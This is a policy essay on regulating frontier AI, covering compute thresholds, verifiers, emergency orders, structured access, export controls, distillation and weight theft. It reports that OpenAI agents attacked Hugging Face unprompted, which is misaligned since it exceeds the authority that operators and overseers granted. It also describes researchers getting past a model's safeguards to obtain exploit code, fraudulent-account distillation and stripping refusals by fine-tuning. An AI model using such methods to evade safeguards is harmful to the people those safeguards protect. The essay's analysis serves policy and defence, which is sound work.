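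Efficient training is a bigger problem for the compute threshold. If developers learn to reach the same ability with half the computing power each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today will take 5 × 10^25 in two years and fall outside the law. Distilling a stronger model could get a developer below the threshold sooner. The July text closes one loophole by counting the computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. But it allows the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security only to raise the thresholds, even though it directs that official to take gains in efficiency into account. If efficient models proved dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

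A legislature could use tested capability as the trigger, as the June executive order does for hacking. But nobody knows a model's capabilities before training it, whereas a developer can estimate the computing power in advance and plan for the review. It would work better to combine the two, for instance by requiring a short standard test for any model above 10^25 operations and a full review for those that did well. The test would cost small developers something, but far less than a licence application.

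### Who tests, and who pays them

The July text provides for two kinds of outside check. An auditor visits every large developer once a year and reports whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. An independent verification organisation, which needs a federal licence, judges whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. The organisation must report at least every six months, and its work covers models the developer uses only internally.

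The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. Anthropic's draft bill has a similar rule on pay, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). These rules prevent crude bribery, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products.

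The July text is meant to give verifiers the opposite incentive. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Verifiers would also send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over the wording first. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry.

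These are good rules, but revocation may be too unlikely to deter a verifier from being lenient. Suppose Firm A pays its verifier $20 million a year, and a harsh report carries a 30% chance that Firm A will hire someone else. A harsh report then costs the verifier $6 million on average. A lenient report carries a 2% chance that a failure will come to light and the verifier will lose its licence. The verifier is therefore better off being lenient unless its licence is worth more than $300 million. These numbers are invented, but serious failures are probably much rarer than lost contracts.

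The simplest fix is for the regulator to assign the verifiers and collect their fees from the developers. The fee would be the same, but the developer could no longer reward a friendly verifier with more work. The July text lets the developer choose, partly because its supporters want verifiers to compete and improve their methods faster than a government could revise its rulebook. Each verifier proposes its own tests and has to persuade the government that they are adequate. This competition could produce better tests, but it could also let developers choose the verifier with the easiest ones.

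Government testers avoid the conflict of interest over fees. A coalition that includes ARI (2026) and Consumer Reports asked the Senate in September for mandatory, independent audits, with standards set by the government rather than the companies. Schiff has praised putting truly independent monitors inside the companies and, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), wanted the law to require it. The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators come closest to this, though they would be government staff.

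Finding enough evaluators would be difficult. If an agency has 60 evaluators, and each review occupies ten of them for six weeks, it can complete about 50 reviews a year. Five companies that each submitted one new version a month would need 60 reviews. The agency and private verifiers would also be hiring from the same small pool of people, whom the laboratories want and can pay more. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in June that the evaluation methods and a supply of certified assessors did not yet exist and would take years to build.

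A regulator would need fewer staff if it reviewed only significant changes. It can safely be more lenient about this with Firm A, which can restore the previous version of a hosted model if an unreviewed update goes wrong. Firm B will need fewer reviews because it publishes less often, but each must be more thorough.

### What the developer or the government has to prove

The bills differ most in what happens when the tests are inconclusive. Suppose examiners think there is a 30% chance that a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. The application would fail if the developer had to show with 95% confidence that its model could not do this, but the developer could go ahead if the government had to show that the model was more likely than not to be dangerous.

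The MONITOR Act puts the burden on the developer, since a model can't be released without approval. The July version of the FRONTIER Act puts it on the government. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Commerce Secretary would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk to issue a final order, and would have to justify it if the developer asked for a hearing. The September draft seems to fall between the two, since the Secretary could make the developer show that it had been careful. But a developer that took every reasonable step could still produce a dangerous model.

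The July text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping the developer's control.

The text also addresses marginal risk by excluding information that people can already get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same instructions, but apparently not last year's open model. This would stop developers from justifying each release by the one before it. However, another clause covers only weapons assistance that is "not publicly available", so a lawyer for Firm B could argue that an open model makes its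 assistance public and so falls outside that clause.

Firm B will find it harder than Firm A to prove its model safe. Firm A has to show what customers can do with its service, and if the examiners are unsure, the firm can offer conditions. It might limit the model to 1,000 vetted customers for three months, block questions about virology or agree to report suspicious accounts. The examiners can then grant a licence they would otherwise have refused. Firm B can't promise anything about how strangers will use the weights, so the examiners will usually have to grant or refuse its application outright.

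*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) made a similar objection to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. It argued that requiring developers to confirm a large model's safety before release would block large open models entirely. This is right about a law that requires assurance about everything people might later do with the model, but too strong for one that sets a limit on dangerous capability, because a developer can test an altered model against that limit.

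Tests can miss some of a model's abilities, which is a reason to leave a margin for error, and the margin should be larger for Firm B. Suppose a model fails if it completes more than ten of 100 dangerous tasks, and users have typically found ways to raise such scores by half after release. A model that completes eight in testing might eventually complete 12. The regulator could let Firm A host it and require changes if the score rises. Firm B's model would have to score six or below, because a score of seven could rise to 10.5, which is above the limit. This would treat Firm B more strictly without banning publication, and the margin could shrink as tests improved.

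### When the regulator is late

US law sometimes treats an agency's silence as permission. A drug company can usually begin a clinical trial 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, and companies can usually complete a large merger if the antitrust authorities let the waiting period run out. But a drug company can't sell a new drug without the agency's approval, even if the agency misses its deadline.

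If the regulator misses its deadline for deciding on a licence, a sensible statute might let the developer host its model anyway, because the regulator could still order the model switched off if it found a problem a week later. Applying the same rule to publishing a model's weights would be reckless, because a regulator that was one day late would lose the chance to act, so the statute might require an actual decision first.

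That solution lets officials easily ban open release by doing nothing. A regulator that fears blame for an attack would have good reason to leave Firm B's application undecided. Firm B should therefore be able to ask a court to force a decision, and the regulator should have to give written reasons each time it extends the deadline. Courts can already order an agency to act when it delays unreasonably, but the model might be out of date before the lawsuit ends. If open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, a six-month review would roughly double the gap.

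The laws would take time to start. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The July FRONTIER Act might be no faster. Officials would have 180 days to write rules for verifiers, and very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable one getting its licence. Several generations of models could appear in that time. The Institute for Security and Technology worries about the order in which the parts take effect, because if Congress overrode state laws at the start, there would be no working replacement until the federal system was running.

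### Emergency orders, appeals and withdrawal

Under the July FRONTIER Act, which would not require a licence for models, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's training, deployment or internal use of a model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but not if the danger was too urgent. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding.

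These time limits suit Firm A, which can spend 90 days repairing its safeguards and then ask the Secretary to lift the order. If Firm B's model is dangerous because of the knowledge it contains, waiting doesn't make it safer. The Secretary would have to make a new finding about four times a year for as long as the danger lasted, and Firm B could legally publish the model if the Secretary missed one renewal.

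The word "imminent" looks less restrictive here than in Anthropic's draft. The July text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so a risk may qualify if it exists now, even if nobody is yet planning an attack. On that reading, the Secretary could stop Firm B before it published a dangerous model. But a court might well read the phrase more narrowly, so a drafter who wants the broader meaning should state it. Hashim considers Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, halting a model would require a judge, as The News International reports, and evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department.

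The July bill would also take some power away from the executive. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An improvised intervention like the one against Anthropic in June would have to follow the statute, with reasons, a time limit and a right of appeal. These protections may be the most valuable part of the bill for a developer of either kind.

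A developer that objected to an order could have an expedited hearing, then challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington and then in the appeals court. A judge can suspend an order against Firm A while the case continues and restore it if the government wins. If a judge suspends an order against Firm B, the firm can publish the weights immediately, and the government's appeal would then be pointless. Judges might therefore leave the order against Firm B in place until the case ended, by which time the model could be obsolete. An order against publication also raises a constitutional question that an order to switch off a server may not.

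An emergency order can do much less after publication, partly because the power covers only the conduct of frontier developers. A cloud company that rents out Firm B's model but has never trained a frontier model seems to be outside that power.

**Penalties.** The July bill would fine a developer up to $10 million a day for violating an emergency order and make wilful violations a crime. The daily fine would work well against Firm A, which could owe up to $3.65 billion if it kept a banned model running for a year. Firm B, however, could publish the weights on Monday, remove them on Tuesday and argue that it owed only $10 million. The harm would be permanent, so a law should base the fine for publishing on the seriousness of the act rather than its duration. The criminal penalty would deter Firm B's executives more than the fine would.

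Breaching the bill's ordinary duties carries fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and failing to register carries a fine of $10,000 a day. The SAFE AI Act would also impose civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

### Who answers for a modified copy

Suppose a student downloads Firm B's model, which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and spends an afternoon fine-tuning it to write better poetry. The July FRONTIER Act counts the original training as well as the fine-tuning, so the student's version is also a frontier model. If fine-tuning a model counts as having "trained" it, the student is now a frontier developer. The student would then have to publish a report on the new version's risks before sharing it, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. Congress presumably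 doesn't intend this.

The European Commission's guidelines use a threshold to avoid such results. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes responsible for the new version only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. That protects the student, but it usually also exempts the person who makes the most dangerous change, because removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that amount.

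A draft statute by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, would make whoever fine-tunes or substantially modifies the weights the developer of that version. This rule is clear and seems fair to Firm B, but the person who strips out the safeguards may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, leaving a hospital that suffers an attack with nobody worth suing. If the law makes Firm B pay instead, it must insure against everything strangers might do with its model for as long as copies exist. Few companies could do that, so unlimited liability could end open frontier releases about as effectively as a ban.

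The SAFE AI Act's liability rules therefore matter a great deal to open developers, as does whether they would need permission to publish. Their worry about permission is mostly justified. As Hashim and colleagues describe the discussion draft, Firm B would have to wait for the government's tests and pass them, even though the draft does not create a licence like the MONITOR Act's. Firm A would have to do the same, so the requirement is closer to a common safety test than to a closed-only rule.

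The worry about modified versions is less well founded. Hashim and colleagues describe liability for unintended actions that developers' models take against third parties. The clearest case is the July break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. If a criminal fine-tunes Firm B's model and orders it to attack a hospital, the criminal intended the attack, so it would probably not count as unintended. The case is harder if an honest retailer fine-tunes the model and its copy breaks into a supplier's computers unprompted. Firm B might be liable if a court still regards the copy as Firm B's model, but the retailer's changes might also have caused the behaviour.

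A reasonable compromise would be to hold Firm B responsible for changes it could easily foresee. It knows that people will remove the refusals, so it should answer for dangerous abilities that were already in the model, but not for those that someone else added with a specialist dataset. Courts already ask similar questions when a buyer alters a machine and it injures somebody. The cause would be harder to trace with AI, since investigators might have to compare the altered model with the original, which they could do only if they had copies of both.

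### Licensing the company instead of the model

Many of these difficulties come from treating a model as a finished product, like a drug. Firm A may change its model every few weeks, and some of the worst failures have involved models that no customer used. The alternative is to regulate the company, as bank supervisors do. A supervisor checks whether a bank has enough capital, competent managers and a working system for noticing bad loans, rather than approving each loan itself. It can intervene if the bank becomes unsafe.

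The July FRONTIER Act is partly a law of this kind. A company's revenue and spending determine most of its duties. The verifiers examine its safety framework, its governance and how it monitors risks, but they don't approve individual models. Large developers would also have to send the government a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

Regulating the company suits failures like OpenAI's in 2026, which involved lapses in monitoring and containment that examining the finished model would not have revealed. It also deals better with efficient training, because a firm that spends billions on AI remains covered even if its next model needs less computing power. A law that also has a compute threshold, as the FRONTIER Act does, could lose this advantage.

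It fits Firm B poorly, because a company's good practices largely stop mattering for a model once its weights are public. Even if Firm B had excellent managers, a generous safety budget and a perfect record, the supervisor would be examining a company that no longer controlled what happened with the model.

Company size is also a poor guide to the danger of a published model. A small firm that trains cheaply can release a model as capable as a large firm's, and thousands of other companies may then run it. Licensing all of them would be impractical for a supervisor and would burden users such as a clinic that summarises notes with the model.

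Supervision could still cover Firm B's decision to publish, including who made it, what evidence they had and whether anyone could say no. The July text partly provides for this. It gives the release of a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" when the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. If Firm B had already been hosting its model, it would have to publish a new report by the time it released the weights, but it would not have to wait for a reply.

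A legislature could turn that report into an application. The regulator would supervise both companies in the same way while they trained and hosted their models, and would examine a model most closely when its developer wanted to give up control of it. That would save scarce staff for the decision that nobody can reverse. However, Firm A would face continuous supervision while Firm B would also face one difficult examination, so the two firms would have different duties meant to control the same danger.

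## Controlling who may use or copy a closed model

A closed-only rule makes sense only if Firm A can control its own model. Firm A must know roughly who its customers are and be able to stop the dangerous ones. It must also prevent rival laboratories, thieves and its own staff from making a copy that works without the firm's safeguards.

### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave its name to the practice of letting people use an AI system without handing over the system itself. Its main example was GPT-3, an OpenAI text generator that came before ChatGPT. OpenAI hosted the model and decided which kinds of application to allow.

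Shevlane notes that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. Publishing only the safe part of the information rarely works. In 2019, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT might say offensive things, so they published it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had a working chatbot. A hosted service avoids this problem because it lets people use the model without giving them a copy.

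The developer of a closed model needs to control both its use and its copying. To control who may use the model and for what, the developer can train it to refuse some requests or vet applicants for access. Controls on copying include security against theft and limits on how many questions a customer may ask, since someone with enough answers can train an imitation. Without controls on copying, even excellent vetting is of little use, because a person with a copy can use the model without being vetted.

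Shevlane acknowledges that this gives developers a lot of power. He suggests that governments could regulate access, as they regulate who may buy alcohol. Like Seger and colleagues, he doubts that publication gives the public much say over AI. However, customers of a hosted model have no say either unless a government or other public body gives them one.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's newest models are an example of structured access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy access to Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic offers Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to applicants it has vetted.

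Fable's safeguards rely heavily on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger. If a classifier flags a hacking request, the service passes it to a weaker model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who finds a small gap in the safeguards is unlikely to reach anything dangerous. This causes unnecessary refusals for honest customers, which Anthropic has since reduced. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said that the public model could now look for software flaws, though not write attacks that exploit them, and that its cyber safeguards would interrupt programmers about 60% less often.

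A security team that needs more access can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Applicants describe their work and confirm that they have certain security measures. They may also have to show a government photo ID and take a live selfie, both of which an outside company, Persona, holds for Anthropic (Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*). Anthropic considers whether a government could force the applicant to share its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It can narrow or withdraw access later.

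OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak. The two companies' tiers match roughly as follows.

| Who can get access | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Fable | Models with standard safeguards |
| Approved individuals and organisations | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| Approved organisations only | Red Team Access | Daybreak Red |
| Organisations that pass a further review | Specialized Access, reviewed with the US government | GPT-6 Cyber |

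OpenAI forbids approved users from reselling their access or passing it on. An honest researcher's account could also be stolen, so individual members have had to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey since 1 September, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

This kind of vetting works for a limited number of security teams, but no company can spend a week reviewing each of several hundred million ordinary users. For ordinary users, the developer relies mostly on classifiers and monitoring. Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Many businesses dislike leaving their data with a supplier, so Anthropic is introducing a system in which customers store the data themselves. Automated checks still run, but by default the customer's own staff do any human review. This is a sensible compromise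 for a bank worried about one bad employee, but it gives weaker protection when the customer is the bad actor.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that the labs help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. A security company that Anthropic turns down may have to compete with rivals that Anthropic has approved. Under a closed-only rule, that company could not use an open frontier model from an American developer instead, so a legislature should probably give it a right to appeal the refusal.

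### The export directive of June 2026

In June the US government took over one of these access decisions from Anthropic. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report.

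At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before it could let any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those on its own staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening but kept its other models available.

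The two sides described the danger very differently. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks said that the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the technique narrow and said that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It later reported that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration.

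If Anthropic's tests are right, that demonstration added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. But officials could reasonably have worried that someone who had found one gap might find a bigger one. Anthropic itself expects that somebody will eventually get around most of the safeguards at once.

The shutdown also took the models away from defenders. Within three days, about 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the ban as evidence that customers could not rely on American models, and its shares rose 33%.

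Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable became available again the next day.

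By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupted harmless programming more often. The company had also promised to look for security risks and report them, work with the government on how to release current and future models, and disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

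The promises may matter more than the classifier because they cover models that do not exist yet. Some of the promises resemble duties in the bills before Congress, but the government got them from one company through a private letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not have to. S&P Global (2026) also quotes him saying companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary testing framework.

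### Whether hosted access is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports and takes effect without the public comment that a new regulation usually requires. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never used one to restrict a model for every foreigner.

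Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Congress has authorised interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation covers exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation is an odd basis for the order, which also applied to people with no apparent connection to those services, such as a nurse in Canada.

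The government relied on the concept of a deemed export to reach foreigners inside the United States. If an American engineer gives controlled technical information to an Indian colleague in Texas, the law can treat this as an export to India. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States. It could apply to Fable only if answering a foreign customer's question counted as releasing the technology.

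Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls that "a considerable stretch". Customers see the model's answers, never its weights or code. In 2016 the export bureau explained that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release. Mayer Brown adds that companies have relied on the bureau's opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 to treat remote use of software as not being an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have that power.

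The government might reply that a foreign laboratory can imitate a model's abilities by collecting its answers, so access amounts to release. The Harvard essay compares this to export rules that leave the machine-readable version of a program out of deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. It argues that the possibility of imitating Fable likewise should not make access to the model a controlled release.

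Under another theory Rozenshtein discusses, individual answers could be controlled technology if they contained information needed to make or use something already under export control, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This theory seems to fit the law better, but it supports blocking only those answers. To justify cutting off every foreign user, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

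Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which left little for a court to decide. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits weights much better than hosted access, though publishing weights raises separate legal questions. A legislature that wants officials to be able to restrict hosted access should therefore grant that power explicitly, require them to give reasons, and allow appeals.

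### Sorting customers by nationality

An internet address gives some idea of where a customer is, but not of the customer's citizenship. A passport check would show citizenship, but a French passport does not show whether its holder is a permanent resident of the United States and therefore allowed to use the model.

Many users also never open an account with the developer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that companies build models into internal tools, customer services and automated agents. When a request arrives from a sales platform, Anthropic may not know whether the user is in Ohio or Manila. The platform would have to check its own users, and so would any business with a product built on it.

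Even if a service could check nationality perfectly, a ban on foreigners would mostly shut out harmless people. In a hypothetical service with 60 million foreign users, of whom 1,000 are dangerous, the ban would exclude 59,999,000 harmless people. The dangerous users could still ask an American to open an account for them, and a foreign intelligence service would presumably have little trouble finding one. Rozenshtein notes that the ban could also keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards, because AI companies employ many foreigners.

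The government seems to have recognised at least part of this. Its letter of 26 June approved organisations and let each include its foreign employees, which is roughly how the companies' own vetting programmes work. Vetting organisations is a much more promising way to control a dangerous hosted model than checking nationality, but it would not have brought back Fable, which was meant for everybody.

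### What distillation can copy

A competitor can also gain some of a closed model's abilities by distillation, which means training its own model on the closed model's answers. Distillation does not recover the original weights, and *DistillGuard* (2026) distinguishes it from research that has extracted small parts of a commercial model's structure. The competitor needs its own model to start from and the computing power to train it. The abilities it gains depend on the questions it asks, so its model might become very good at programming but stay ordinary at medicine.

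One defence is to reveal less with each answer. A language model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, and some services show customers the most likely options and their probabilities along with the answer. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to copy the abilities of a mathematical language model in the laboratory. Training on this partial list of probabilities recovered 12% of the target ability, training on the full list recovered 56%, and training on text the model had generated recovered 96%. The percentages might differ for a frontier model, but the result suggests that hiding the probabilities would give Firm A little protection, because it still has to sell the text.

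Safeguards do help in one respect, because a copier cannot train on an answer the service refused to give. But hacking draws on general programming skill, which the service sells to everyone. Anthropic also thinks an imitation is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

The most detailed public account of large-scale distillation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). The company accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses and other account data, in some cases with help from other companies.

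That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A busy programmer might have that many in a few weeks, so a quota low enough to stop the copying would also stop many ordinary customers. Anthropic instead looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly request the same narrow skill. When Anthropic bans an account, the companies that illicitly resell access replace it with another.

In April the White House similarly accused China of stealing American labs' intellectual property on an industrial scale (Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models*, 2026). In July its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3 (Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*). China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and said distillation was common in both countries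 (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

Copying Fable's answers can hardly explain most of what Kimi K3 can do. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, Fable had been publicly available for only about 18 days, because of the shutdown in June. Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers to improve a nearly finished model, since copying can start quickly. Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's launch.

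Distillation is a serious problem for a closed-only rule. If a laboratory outside the rule's reach can use it to copy part of a closed model and publish the result, some of the abilities the rule was meant to keep closed will become public anyway. They will probably appear later and in a weaker form, so a supporter can still value the rule for the delay.

The measures against copying all burden honest customers. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, which copiers often used. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new programming accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning. This closed a known route for copying but will eventually break a small number of customers' software.

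Researchers are also trying to alter a model's answers slightly so that they remain useful to people but make poor training material. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes defences against distillation as at an early stage. For now, finding and closing suspicious accounts is probably more useful. This works better when companies share what they find, but their worries about antitrust law make sharing harder.

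### Theft and insiders

Theft of the weights is worse than distillation because the thief gets the complete model. In 2024 RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues) set out five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker. The first should stop amateurs, and the second should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. The third should stop criminal gangs and insiders, the fourth routine operations by the most capable states, and the fifth those states' highest-priority operations. RAND thought that no company could reach the fifth level at the time and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

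These levels are still useful for stating what a licence requires. But AI agents can now do much of an attacker's work, so each level probably takes more effort to reach than it did in 2024.

Two incidents from October 2026 show how outsiders and insiders might get close to a laboratory's secrets. In one, the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, as eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

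On 9 October police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested*.

Neither case is known to have exposed any weights, so neither is evidence that the laboratories cannot protect them. A company may guard its weights far better than its payroll. But a more patient attacker could learn from internal messages and overheard meetings who has access to the weights and where the company keeps them.

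A company can reduce the risk by keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. Keeping fewer copies may limit how it sells the model. Anthropic sells Fable through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, which presumably means keeping the model in more data centres. Strict limits on access could slow safety work, because researchers who study a model's internals for signs of deception need close access to the weights. Background checks and monitoring of staff would help against insiders, but employees may resent them, and a rule that excluded foreigners would deprive the company of many of its best people.

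A company can also limit how much data leaves the computers that hold the weights, since the model's answers are far smaller than the file of weights. If the file were 1,000 gigabytes and a server could send out only five gigabytes a day (both invented figures), a thief would need 200 days to copy it from that server, which gives the company a good chance of noticing. The limit would have to be high enough to serve paying customers, and staff would need a slower, supervised way to move the file for legitimate reasons.

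A legislature could make one of RAND's security levels a condition of Firm A's licence. If firms still cannot reach the fifth level, requiring it might stop them from building frontier models at all. Requiring only the third would leave the weights exposed to foreign intelligence services. Someone who mainly fears criminals might tolerate that, because a state that steals a frontier model has good reason not to share it, but someone who mainly fears the state would not.

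## Whether publication of weights can be stopped in practice

A ban on publication has to stop firms that want to release their weights, and several of the most capable of these firms are in China. Strong security doesn't solve this problem because it helps only firms that want to keep their weights private.

People who argue about whether such a ban could work often have different aims in mind. A government might want to stop its own firms from publishing, to stop businesses from using a model already public, or to stop a determined criminal from getting a copy. The reporter Tony Peng, quoted in MacCarthy's Tech Policy Press article, objects that a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, because bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. That is a good objection to a ban on using Kimi K3, which anyone can already download, but a weak one to an order that stops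 Firm B from posting a model nobody else has.

MacCarthy compares Peng's objection to the slogan that outlawing guns would leave only outlaws with guns. The comparison is fair for businesses and casual users, whom a law can deter. But gun laws also work because the police can seize guns, whereas seizing one copy of a model leaves all the other copies working.

### Following the file

Suppose Firm B finishes training a model and posts the weights, which then spread to other websites, cloud companies and private machines. A government could intervene at several points.

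| Where the file is | Who could receive an order | What the order would achieve | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training company | The developer | No outsider gets the weights | Theft, leaks and foreign developers |
| Hosting site | A repository such as Hugging Face | Most people lose the easy download | Earlier downloads and foreign sites |
| Mirrors and peer-to-peer networks | Internet providers and people who share the file | Copying becomes slower and riskier | Copies that no central server holds |
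| Cloud companies | Firms that offer the model or rent out servers | Businesses lose the convenient way to run it | Foreign clouds and disguised use |
| A business's own machines | The business | Law-abiding businesses delete it | Anyone willing to hide a copy |

An order to the developer before release is by far the best option, because it goes to one known company and there are no copies to chase. After release, officials have very little time. Peng says that people share published weights around the world in minutes. The largest models probably take hours. A hypothetical 1,000-gigabyte file would take about two and a quarter hours to download at one gigabit per second. That is still much faster than most governments can issue an order.

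Removing the file from Hugging Face would reduce access somewhat, because many programs fetch models from there automatically and a mildly curious person might not look elsewhere. But Hugging Face would also have to find the modified versions that users had posted under other names, and it could not remove copies from ModelScope, a repository that Alibaba runs.

In a peer-to-peer network, people who have downloaded parts of a file pass them directly to one another, so officials have no central server to shut down. They could block the websites that list such files and prosecute people who share them, which would probably deter most students but few criminals. If the developer had published a checksum, a short code computed from the file, downloaders could use it to confirm that a copy was genuine without having to trust its source.

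Some cloud companies offer open models by name, and they could comply with a ban the same day. Others rent out servers and usually don't know what their customers run on them. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Few criminals own such hardware, so requiring identification for large rentals would be a real obstacle for some of them. Others would rent abroad, use a stolen account or make do with a compressed version. Hedlin points out that some open models are already small enough to run on a personal device.

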